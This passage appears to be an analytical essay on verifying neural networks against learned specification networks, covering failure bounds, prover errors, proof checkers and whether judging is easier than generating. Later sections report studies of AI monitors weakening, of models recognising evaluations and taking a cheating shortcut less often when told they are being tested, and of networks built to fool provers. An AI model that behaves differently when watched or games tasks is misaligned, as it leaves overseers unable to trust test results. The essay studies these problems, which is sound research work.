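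Testing 100 versions against human labels, with a fresh set of 150 images for each, would need 15,000 labelled signs. With the proof, only g needs labelled signs, and 150 are enough. At the stricter target of one failure in a million frames, the totals are 3 million without the proof and 30,000 with it.

In return, the prover must succeed on every version the team wants to release, and the team must keep g unchanged. If a counterexample exposes a fault in g and someone retrains it, the old measurement doesn't apply to the retrained network. The team must then measure g again on new labelled images that nobody used in the repair.

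The unlabelled test loses less here than the direct test. Because nobody has to label the frames, a team can draw a million new ones for each version and keep most of the benefit of a well-measured g without any proof. But it cannot get the proof's coverage of rare and hostile images that way.

### When the inputs change

Both factors in the bound are averages over the frames that the car meets on the road, so measurements on other frames may be poor estimates of them. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a benchmark score, which summarises behaviour on selected tasks, from reliability, which is the probability of delivering the required service without failure in future use under stated conditions. The score can contribute to a reliability claim when its sampling matches the intended use, or when a justified argument connects the two.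 The paper is about people who bring different tasks to the same language model, but the distinction also applies to a detector when its frames come from a different car.

A new version of f can change the frames, because how a car drives affects what its camera records. A version that drives faster gets more motion blur. One that follows lorries closely has more signs blocked from view, and one that brakes late records signs from closer and at steeper angles.

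Suppose g misses 0.5% of signs in sharp frames and 8% in blurred ones. Under the old version of f, 10% of the frames with signs are blurred, so g misses 1.25% of signs overall. The new version drives faster, so 40% of those frames are blurred and the miss rate rises to 3.5%. The bound has nearly tripled, although g is unchanged and the proof is still correct. An engineer can recompute the miss rate from the new mix of frames without new labels, but only if g was measured separately on sharp and blurred frames.

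Changes in other people's behaviour can also invalidate a test result. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is not certain, because a car with a rate of exactly one per million miles would complete such a run about 37% of the time, and the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that human drivers may grow more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and the assessment might then no longer hold even for an unchanged car.

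None of this applies to the proved part, which guarantees that f brakes whenever g outputs yes on an image in the stated set, however often each image occurs. After a change in traffic or weather, only g needs to be measured again, and the new figure applies to every version of f that meets the same conditions.

### Why an output judge gives no such bound

With the medical chatbot, g labels replies and the requirement is that g(f(x)) = harmless for every question x. A failure is now a harmful reply. After a successful proof g labels every reply harmless, so every harmful reply that f gives is one that g misses:

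> P(failure) = P(f(x) is harmful and g labels it harmless)

The system under verification, f, now appears on the right-hand side because it determines which replies g evaluates. In the braking case, whether a frame contains a sign and whether g detects it are both fixed before f issues its command.

Suppose testers collected 150 harmful replies from older chatbots and g caught them all, so its miss rate on such replies is at most 2%. A new chatbot might answer every question with the same dangerous dose of a drug, worded so that g labels it harmless. This chatbot meets the requirement for every x and does harm every time. The 2% bound still holds for the older replies. But a chatbot passes the proof only if g labels all its replies harmless, so g misses 100% of any harmful replies it gives, and measurements on other chatbots' replies don't limit how many there are.

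The effect can be calculated when the generator f stays fixed and g only filters its outputs. Suppose f produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. If g misses 2% of the bad outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, 2 bad and 855 good outputs get through. The share of bad outputs falls from 10% to about 0.23%, and the filter discards 143 outputs, 45 of them good. This calculation holds only if the 2% miss rate was measured on f's own bad outputs, and optimising f against g can undo the gain.

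A proof about the same generator would fail, because the 98 bad outputs that g catches and the 45 good ones that it rejects are all counterexamples. Someone would have to change the generator to make it pass, most likely by training it against g, and the measured 2% would then no longer apply. So for an output judge, the filter has firmer statistical support than the proof.

### Running g in the car instead

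A carmaker could do the same with the stop-sign detector by installing g in the car and braking whenever it outputs yes:

> f*(x) = decelerate if g(x) = yes, and f(x) otherwise

The combined system f* meets the requirement for every image by construction, which anyone can check by reading the line above. The failure bound is the same and still carries over to later versions of f. This design doesn't require a prover to succeed or a developer to retrain f to satisfy g. Both designs brake unnecessarily at the same rate, about 36 frames an hour if 0.1% of frames trigger a false alarm at ten frames a second. The override also gives engineers a record of each case in which f would have driven on.

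This arrangement is already typical for AI agents, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). One frontier agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, so as to stop it before it causes harm. The monitor is an output judge, so its misses depend on what the monitored agent does. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening in newer models, some faster than the team had anticipated. A miss rate measured on last year's agents is therefore a poor guide to the rate for this year's. A proof against the same judge would not help with that, for the reason given above.

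If an override enforces the same property with less effort, the proof is worth having only where no safe fallback exists. The stop sign is an easy example because braking is nearly always acceptable. But a controller landing an aircraft in gusty wind cannot replace a rejected command with no command, and a chatbot that declines to answer someone with symptoms of a heart attack also does harm. In such cases it is better to know beforehand that the system will never produce an output that would have to be blocked.

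A shortage of time or hardware is another reason, since a proof needs g only in the laboratory. This reason applies less often than one might expect, because a network small enough for a prover is usually small enough to run. The traffic-sign detectors of Xie and colleagues had three hidden layers of five neurons each. Running one takes about 1,340 multiplications per image, against roughly 3,900 for f, the network it was meant to check, so running both would take about a third more arithmetic than running f alone. The reason does apply when the processor is already full or a command is due within microseconds.

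The strongest case for a proof concerns whole trajectories, because an override acts on only one frame at a time. On an icy road, a sign may come into view when the car is already going too fast to stop. The car brakes in that frame, as the requirement demands, but still slides past the sign. By the time a check on the current frame detects the problem, no command can fix it. Keeping the car out of that state depends on a long sequence of earlier commands. A proof could cover all such sequences in advance, but it would also need a model of how the car moves, and that model would become part of the trusted base.

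### Vacuous proofs

If g never outputs yes, the braking requirement is what logicians call vacuously true, and a proof of it carries no information.

The failure bound shows whether the proof is vacuous, provided that somebody has measured g's miss rate. A detector that never outputs yes misses 100% of signs, so the bound is 1% × 100% = 1%. That is just the share of frames with a sign in them, which the team knew before it started. A proof can also be partly vacuous. If g outputs yes for half of the signs, the bound is 0.5%, and the proof does not cover the other half.

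The requirement also holds trivially if f brakes on every image, because the car then never moves and so can't run a stop sign. A short test drive would reveal the constant braking, but the bound does not.

Anyone who publishes a successful proof should therefore report how many labelled signs g misses and how often it outputs yes on ordinary frames. As a quick preliminary check, the user can remove f from the query and have the prover search for an image in the set on which g outputs yes. If there is none, the original proof is vacuous. If the prover finds one, the user still has to look at it, because it may be random noise and g may still miss real signs.

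Xie and colleagues report neither the accuracy of g nor how often it outputs yes, so a reader cannot tell whether their successful proofs on traffic signs are vacuous. Every traffic-sign network passed, which is surprising and gives some reason for doubt, because the test was demanding. They placed no restriction on the input, so f had to name the right class for every possible 16 × 16 image, including noise, for which g output yes.

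Another possible explanation, besides the low resolution of the images, is that the detectors seldom or never output yes. If the training images came in equal numbers from all 43 types of sign, a detector that always outputs no would be right about 98% of the time, and a network with 15 hidden neurons could well learn to do the same. This conjecture is easy to test because Xie and colleagues published their specification networks. The suspicion doesn't apply to the digit detectors, at least wherever the prover returned a counterexample, since each counterexample is an image on which the detector outputs yes.

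### When test results are a poor guide

Every calculation so far relies on the assumptions that the test cases resemble later use and that the system behaves the same way during testing and later use. Recent work on large language models casts doubt on both assumptions.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 new questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted as solved only if the model was right consistently, across repeated tries and all four variants. A correct answer to one variant was therefore weaker evidence about the others than the single-try scores suggest.

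The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. The drop between the two scores is still relevant to anyone who tests on single examples, because testing a network on three well-lit photographs of a sign does not establish what it will do with a fourth taken from slightly further left.

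If g outputs yes on the fourth photograph, a proof guarantees that f brakes. But g may detect the sign in one frame and miss it in the next, and when g misses it, the requirement places no constraint on f. Of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded, 73% were in visual perception, which is the stop-sign detector's whole task. Their subjects were large general-purpose models, so the figure does not transfer to a small detector. It still suggests that a team should measure g on clusters of near-identical frames as well as on isolated ones.

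The assumption that a system behaves the same way in tests and in use is more doubtful, at least for language models. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that in 96% of runs in a test AISI conducted before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was under evaluation. If a model acts differently when it thinks it is being tested, then 150 clean results, or even 150,000, describe only its behavior in tests. The rule of three then gives no valid bound on the failure rate in use, because it assumes that the trials are a fair sample of that use.

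How much behaviour changes seems to vary from model to model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that its author calls very tentative, reports results from a task that offered an easy way to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

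Test scores can also be too low. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Scores moved in one direction when the stated purpose was true and in the other when it was false. A test score for such a model may therefore be too high or too low, and the team that relies on it may not know which.

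A proof over all inputs avoids this difficulty for f, because the requirement then holds whether or not an input looks like a test. For language models this advantage is so far only theoretical, since the networks in the 2026 verification contest were far smaller than any of the models in these studies. The difficulty also applies to g. A team has to test its judge to find out how many harmful replies it misses, and a judge that is itself a large language model may also behave differently in a test.

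## Does it help that the specification network is smaller and narrower?

Defenders of neural specifications can accept that g is a trained network but still argue that it is easier to trust than f. A driving network has to steer, accelerate and brake in every kind of traffic, while g only has to recognise stop signs. Xie and colleagues call specification networks "highly specialized", and it is natural to assume that they are also small.

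Being small and being narrow are separate advantages, and a network can have one without the other. A network is small if it has few parameters, the weights and biases that training adjusts. It is narrow if it answers only one question.

### Counting the parameters

Xie and colleagues list the number of neurons in every layer of their networks, which determines the parameter counts. In the digit experiment, f takes 784 pixels as input and has three hidden layers of ten neurons each and ten outputs. The first layer has 784 × 10 weights and 10 biases, or 7,850 parameters, and each of the three later layers adds 110, for a total of 8,180. The detector g for a single digit has the same hidden layers but only two outputs, so it has 8,092 parameters.

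| Requirement on f | Images | Parameters of f | Parameters of g | g relative to f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If g detects class c, f outputs c | Digits | 8,180 | 8,092 | 99% |
| | Traffic signs | 3,955 | 1,357 | 34% |
| If the autoencoder g reconstructs the image well, f is confident | Digits | 2,080 | 4,126 | 198% |
| | Traffic signs | 3,043 | 5,386 | 177% |
| Outputs of f and g differ by at most ε | Digits | 16,750 | 16,750 | 100% |
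| | Traffic signs | 13,063 | 13,063 | 100% |

Narrowing the task from ten digits to one removed 88 parameters. Nearly all the weights are in the first layer, which takes the pixels as input, and a detector for one digit needs the same pixels. The traffic-sign detector is a third of the size of f because its designers chose layers of five neurons instead of twelve. The autoencoder also has a single task, but it is almost twice as large as f because it has to output a whole picture.

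In this experiment, g is clearly smaller than f in one row out of six. That doesn't refute the reply, because a production driving network would be far larger than any of these networks, and a stop-sign detector might well be a small fraction of its size. But anyone who relies on g being small has to count its parameters rather than infer its size from its task.

### What size buys and what narrowness buys

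A small g makes verification easier, because every extra ReLU neuron can double the number of combinations. For the traffic signs, f has 36 hidden neurons and g has 15, which allows up to 2⁵¹ combinations. If g were as large as f, there would be up to 2⁷², about two million times as many. Provers avoid checking most of these combinations, but they still slow down as networks grow.

However, the prover has to handle f in the same query. If f alone is too large, shrinking g won't help. So a small g helps the prover most when f is also small, but then g's size gives little reason to trust it more than f.

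A narrower specification network is easier to test. A classifier for 43 traffic signs can mistake any sign for any other, so it can make 43 × 42 = 1,806 kinds of error. A stop-sign detector can only miss a stop sign or raise a false alarm, and only the misses weaken the guarantee. To show that the classifier errs on at most 2% of each class, a team must test it on about 150 labelled images per class, or 6,450 in all, and find no errors. To show that the detector misses at most 2% of stop signs, the team needs the same result on about 150 images of stop signs.

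A narrower specification network saves images for a carmaker that wants assurance about stop signs and little else. The saving disappears if every class matters, because the method of Xie and colleagues uses one detector per class, and 43 detectors need the same 6,450 images.

People also say that tests can cover more of a narrow network's domain. This is more plausible if "domain" means the conditions that affect the answer than if it means the set of possible inputs. An engineer can list most of what makes a stop sign hard to see (distance, angle, fading, snow, a branch in front of it) and collect images of each, while the corresponding list for a driving network has no obvious end. For possible inputs, the claim is wrong, because g takes the same image as f. Even a picture of 16 × 16 pixels with 256 shades each can take 256²⁵⁶ forms, a number with 617 digits, and no test set covers a noticeable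 share of them.

It is less clear that a small network has fewer ways to go wrong. A shorter ordinary program gives its programmer fewer places to make a mistake. But making a network smaller can add errors, because with fewer weights it has less capacity to tell a faded stop sign from a red advertisement.

### The price of a small network

Once the proof succeeds, g's misses set the limit on failures, so a g that misses more gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose a team can choose between two detectors for g. The small one misses 2% of stop signs, and the prover succeeds with it. The large one misses 0.2%, but the prover runs out of time. If signs appear in 1% of frames, the small detector and the proof limit failures to 2 in 10,000 frames.

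With the large detector, the team has to test f against g instead. If it finds no disagreement in a million unlabelled frames, the limit on failures is 0.23 in 10,000, made up of 0.2 for g's misses and 0.03 for undetected disagreements. That is almost nine times lower than the limit for the smaller detector with a proof. The proof still protects better against rare or hostile images on which g outputs yes, but a team that shrinks its detector to get a proof may lose more than it gains.

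Results from the 2026 verification competition show the same trade-off between accuracy and ease of verification. Ladner and colleagues report that one benchmark includes two versions of a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The wider version classifies 85.37% of test images correctly, compared with 83.54% for the standard version. But the prover could certify only 60.28% of images against small pixel changes with the wider version, compared with 66.04% with the standard one, and it ran out of time more than twice as often on the wider version. On a harder set of photographs, the wider version did slightly better on both measures, so the trade-off, though common, is not inevitable.

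Researchers also make networks weaker so that provers can handle them. For the competition's vision-transformer benchmark, they cut the number of layers and attention heads because such networks are hard to verify. The two networks classify about 60% and 62% of their test images correctly. Their low accuracy also comes partly from training them to resist hostile changes to the image, which often reduces accuracy somewhat. Other researchers replaced the main part of an object detector with a much smaller network, also to make it easier to verify.

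Three networks in the competition recognise German traffic signs, the task closest to the stop-sign example. They have between 905,120 and 1,775,264 parameters, so even the smallest is about 670 times the size of the detector in the 2022 experiment. The smallest gets 95.28% of signs right. Another has about 100,000 more parameters but gets 81.54%, though it also takes smaller images and allows each weight only two possible values. Parameter count is therefore a poor predictor of how often g will miss a sign.

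### How large a network can a prover handle?

The figures below are for α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Written rules about the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
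| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photograph classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image generator with discriminator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | Discriminator's distance estimate fits the request | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Robustness | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The prover resolved every task on a network with 138 million parameters but left more than a third unresolved on networks with fewer than 80,000. Size matters less here than the type of network, how many inputs may vary, and by how much. A robustness proof covers images close to a given one, and the generator's five inputs each vary within a small range.

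Proving "brake whenever g outputs yes" for every image the camera could deliver is a much broader task than proving it around particular pictures. Xie and colleagues proved their detector requirement for all possible 16 × 16 images, but f and g had only 5,312 parameters in total. The competition's safety certificates for controllers must also hold over a whole space of states, and those networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. A small g is therefore nearly necessary for the broadest kind of proof. For robustness around particular pictures, it may be possible to verify a detector with millions of parameters.

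### Where concentrating trust has worked

Much of the reply's appeal comes from the success of proof assistants in software. A proof assistant is a program in which people develop proofs that a computer then checks. It may come with a huge collection of tools for finding proofs, but every finished proof has to pass a small proof checker. A mistake in one of the tools may therefore waste time, but it can't get a false statement accepted as a theorem.

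C compilers offer a good test of whether this helps. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random valid C programs. A tester compiles each program with several compilers, runs the compiled versions and compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler has made a mistake, so nobody has to know the right answer in advance. In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for some.

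One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of a program. According to a passage from the paper, reproduced in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), Csmith found errors in the middle stages of all the other compilers but not in CompCert's, and by early 2011 about six years of processor time had turned up no wrong code from CompCert's development version. Csmith had earlier found wrong-code errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, and the developers then extended the proof to some of those parts.

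In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that run across several machines and have machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, and none was in the protocols that the proofs covered. They then built a toolkit that tests only the places where the bugs occurred, and it detected 13 of the 16.

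With a neural specification, testers can still concentrate their labelled images on g and the rest of the trusted base after a successful proof. The compiler results also suggest that trust is safer when it rests on a small part. Whether that holds for g depends on why it held in the other cases.

### Provers make mistakes too

Provers for neural networks are large programs with a record of errors. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted the answers that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample: 955 by Agate, 94 by NeuralSAT, 58 by nnenum, 14 by SuperSimple, 10 by ACT, 2 by SobolBox, and one each by CORA and α,β-CROWN. The other five tools had none.

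Agate had the most errors, but they are among the least worrying. Its developer blames much of the tool's poor showing on a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples, and a bad counterexample is easy to detect. A false report that a property holds is the dangerous kind of error, but the published counts don't separate the two kinds. The winner's single error came on SoundnessBench, a set of artificial tasks whose designers hid counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them.

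These counts probably understate the number of false proofs. When tools disagree, the organisers accept the answer "violated" only if it comes with a valid counterexample, so a false "holds" earns full marks if no tool finds one. On the vision transformers, ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN could establish this for only 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most tasks with known counterexamples, and warn that it may therefore not reveal unsound tools. ACT's answers on the other 77 properties may all be correct, but the results don't show whether they are.

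SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports "holds" if none of them breaks the rule. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", so they are test results. On the benchmark that checks an image generator against a discriminator, the organisers nevertheless credited it with nine proofs, one more than either of the two best tools, and penalised two of its other answers. They credited it with 204 proofs over the whole main track.

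Vibecheck came second, solved 3,108 tasks and made no recorded mistake. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. That record is excellent, but it is a test result and doesn't show why any particular "holds" answer from Vibecheck is true.

### Why rounding matters

Provers that work with exact numbers don't account for rounding errors. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The result depends on the order of addition, which differs between processors.

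*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by |x| + 1. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises. In the usual 32-bit format, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. A prover that works with exact numbers could correctly prove that the function never falls, and the program in the car would still violate that property.

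Someone who controls the network can exploit the difference. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the precision and order of its calculations, and change their behavior accordingly. These networks misled every prover tested. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, where the prover's bounds hold for exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, where the bounds hold for the outputs the deployed machine computes. They argue that practical soundness takes much more computation.

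Cordeiro and colleagues argue that tools should ideally verify the program that actually runs, or else show that a guarantee about the idealised network also holds for that program. General software verifiers cannot yet do the first reliably. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known correct verdicts. On average, a tool gave the right verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, so about one in five definite answers was wrong.

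Rounding even makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it broke the rule to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another could "refute" it without either being mistaken. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the outputs qualified only to within 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample against another tool's proof.

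### How a small checker removes the prover from the trusted base

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying a mature prover directly as close to infeasible. The alternative is to have the prover write out proofs that a small checker can verify.

The method rests on Farkas's lemma, a theorem about systems of linear inequalities. If such a system has no solution, then there are always multipliers that combine the inequalities into a plain contradiction. In the toy example with one-neuron networks, a counterexample needed x to be above 0.6 and at most 0.5:

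> 0.6 − x < 0
>
> x − 0.5 ≤ 0

Multiplying each line by 1 and adding them cancels the x and leaves the contradiction 0.1 < 0. The proof consists of the two multipliers, 1 and 1. A prover may need hours to find the multipliers for a real network, but a checker only has to multiply, add and look at the sign of the result.

When the prover has to split the problem into cases for the ReLU neurons, the proof becomes a tree with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that every branch leads to a contradiction and that the branches cover all the cases. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the number of splits, and so the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Provers also have to switch off some optimisations when they record proofs.

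In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), a prover called Marabou reported that no counterexample existed for 113 queries. Some of the certificates it produced were incorrect, although the answers themselves were right. This is the better way for such a system to fail, because someone has to try again but nobody gets a false guarantee.

The checker must also be correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) reports a formal proof that the core of a new checker is sound, meaning that it accepts a certificate only if the query has no solution. The checker uses exact arithmetic, so rounding errors cannot affect its results. It accepted all 90 of Marabou's proofs about a network that steers a small robot without a map.

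A newer tool extends Marabou and writes its proofs in a standard format, so users can choose among checkers. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) report in *PICID* that more than 99% of its proofs passed the checker they used, Carcara. The tool gave an unsound answer to one query, and the proof showed which steps could have caused the error. Carcara has no formal proof of correctness, but it has far less code than the prover and uses exact arithmetic.

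Checking a proof removes the need to trust the prover, but the encoding of the networks and g must still be trusted. Isac and colleagues state that their proofs leave out the preprocessing that turns the network and the property into equations, and that the only formally verified checker they know of lacks optimisations that larger networks need. A checked proof is also still about exact arithmetic.

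### Why a small specification network is not like a small proof checker

A proof checker is small, but its correctness can also be defined mathematically. It must accept a certificate only when the inequalities have no solution, and someone could prove in Imandra that it meets this requirement. The corresponding requirement for g is that it outputs yes whenever a stop sign is in view, which nobody can write as a formula.

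CompCert shows that having a written definition of correct behavior matters more than being small. It is a complete compiler, and not a small one, yet six years of processor time spent on random testing found no bugs in the part with a proof. Its developers could prove that part correct because they had a written definition of what C programs mean and what machine instructions do. Small size makes such a proof practical. Without a definition, it only makes g quicker to run and easier for a prover to handle, though it might also make g's workings easier to read.

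A small network can safely stand in for something else if there is such a definition. Elboher and colleagues propose replacing a large network with a smaller, abstract one whenever a proof would be too long. The abstract network merges neurons that behave alike and widens its outputs to allow for the error. The first part of the proof shows that the property holds for the abstract network, and the second shows that any property proved this way also holds for the original. They had not evaluated the idea when they published it, but if the abstraction is faulty, the second part of the proof fails. No comparable proof connects g to real stop signs.

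Reliability theory has a precise version of this contrast. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, consider a safety system with two components, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Component A is complex and fails on a known share of demands, p_A. Component B is so simple, and its designers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may contain no faults at all. The probability that it does contain one is p_B. Littlewood and Rushby show that

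> P(the system fails on a random demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

Engineers usually can't multiply two failure rates like this, because a demand that is hard for one component is often hard for the other. Here p_B is instead the probability that B has any fault, and that doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Once p_A and p_B are known, learning that A failed on a particular demand therefore doesn't change the probability that B is perfect.

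A prover with a proof checker fits this description. A false proof gets through only if the prover errs and the checker accepts the result. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT gave 2,637 correct answers and 94 that were wrong or lacked a counterexample, an error rate of about 3.4%. If an assessor assigns a 1% probability to a fault in a verified checker, the combined rate is at most 0.034%, or about one in 2,900. The 1% is a judgement, but an assessor could defend it by pointing to the checker's length and the proof of its soundness.

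The stop-sign detector g could take the place of B if a carmaker installed it next to f and let either network apply the brakes. In the formula, p_B would then be the probability that g ever misses a sign under any conditions, and nobody would defend a figure much below 1. A miss rate of 2%, or even 0.01%, can't be used as p_B, because any miss rate above zero means that g is imperfect. With p_B equal to 1, the bound is just p_A, the failure rate of f alone.

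## Is judging a result easier than producing it?

Even if g can never be as trustworthy as a proof checker, its developers can argue that g's task is easier than f's. A medical chatbot has to write a reply to whatever a patient asks, while its judge only has to recognise whether a finished reply is harmful. People often recognise good work they could not have produced themselves. If the same is true of networks, g should make fewer mistakes than f, even at the same size.

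In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike stated the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike's example is a large body of code written by a language model. A person would struggle to find the subtle bugs in it, but if another model points to a possible bug, the person can check fairly easily whether the bug is real.

### Where the asymmetry is exact

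For some mathematical problems, judging an answer is vastly easier than producing one. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of two prime numbers with 1,000 digits each. Finding the primes from their product alone is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second by multiplying the two numbers.

Logical formulas provide another example. Take three variables that can each be true or false, and the formula

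> (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (a or not b or not c)

Setting a to true and the other two to false makes every bracket true, which anyone can confirm by reading the formula. Finding such an assignment is harder, because n variables allow 2ⁿ assignments. Computer scientists believe that no method finds one quickly for every formula, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model has found a faster algorithm than many experts thought possible, with a running time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). That is still much slower than checking an assignment, which takes one pass through the formula.

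The advantage disappears when the task is to show that a formula has no satisfying assignment, because there is no single assignment to present. With 100 variables, ruling out every assignment one at a time would take about 10³⁰ checks. Shortcuts exist for many formulas, but most theorists expect that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof.

The claim "no input leads to harm" is harder to prove than to refute. A tester can show that a chatbot is harmful with one question that leads to a harmful reply, but showing that it is harmless requires ruling out every such question. The same imbalance applies to provers for neural networks, which can refute a claim with one counterexample but must cover every input to prove it.

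The prover handles the claim about every input, so g only has to label one reply at a time. This answers the objection when a single reply is easy to judge, but some replies themselves make general claims. If f writes a program and g has to label it secure, g must rule out every input that an attacker could use to break it. Advice that a drug is safe for a patient is harmless only if none of the patient's conditions or other medicines makes the drug dangerous. Leike's example avoids this difficulty because the model names a particular bug. When the model reports no bugs, the person has nothing specific to check.

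### Stop signs have to be recognised, not judged

The reply applies to output judges and gives almost no support to input predicates. When the car's camera delivers an image, g has no finished output to assess. It receives the same pixels as f and has to solve the same perception problem of determining whether a stop sign is in view. Once a network has detected the sign, choosing "decelerate" is trivial. A carmaker can still argue that g recognises signs better than f because g is narrower or has better training data, but those arguments don't depend on judging being easier than producing.

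With images, producing a result can even be easier than judging it. A graphics program can draw a vehicle exactly twenty metres ahead because it starts from the distance, but estimating the distance from the finished picture is harder. In the 2026 competition benchmark that checks an image generator against a discriminator, the generator likewise receives the distance as an input, and the discriminator has to recover it. Developers can therefore train g on drawn pictures whose labels they already know, provided that real pictures look similar enough.

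### Is judging easier in general?

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* collects cases where judging a result is much easier than producing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

Wei doesn't claim that judging a result is easier than producing it for every task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. A medical chatbot's replies are more like the essay and the diet than the sudoku.

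Some of these tasks become easier to judge if people do work in advance. With an answer key, a grader can mark a competition problem quickly, and good test cases save a programmer from reading every line of a submission. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, and when checking is fast, can be done on many solutions at once, and gives graded scores that closely match quality. These conditions are hard to meet for a specification network for medical harm, because doctors may disagree about a reply and no answer key covers every question.

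Alperen Keles, whose earlier essay Wei recommends, has since argued that verifiability is not enough as a general principle. Tests that a machine can run reflect what their author chose to check, and two people are unlikely to write exactly the same tests for the same system.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a more basic objection in 2022. He argued that the belief that judging is easier comes largely from problems in the class NP, which are by definition problems whose solutions are easy to check. On this view, the slogan means only that judging is easier than producing wherever judging is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. Cook's primes are also a counterexample if the task is to produce a number with exactly two prime factors. Multiplying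 two primes immediately gives such a number, but a judge who sees only the product may have no practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes a comparison that helps explain when judging a result is harder than producing it. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce that answer can also judge a proposed one by comparing the two. If a question has many correct answers, a producer needs only one of them, but a judge may have to decide borderline cases. Judging can still be simple when there are many correct answers. For example, there are infinitely many odd numbers, but the last digit is enough to recognise one.

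Medical questions usually have many harmless answers. A chatbot can choose one that is plainly safe, such as advice to see a doctor, while its judge has to classify whatever the chatbot writes, including a plausible dose that is slightly too high. The chatbot may therefore have the easier task when its developers accept cautious replies.

Defenders of the slogan have several answers to Wentworth. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, they argue, and investigators often uncover fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. A judge can also reject work that is hard to assess. If a program is so tangled that nobody can tell whether it stops, the customer can send it back and ask for a simpler one, or for a proof. Defenders also stress that they claim only that judging is easier than producing, which doesn't imply that it is easy.

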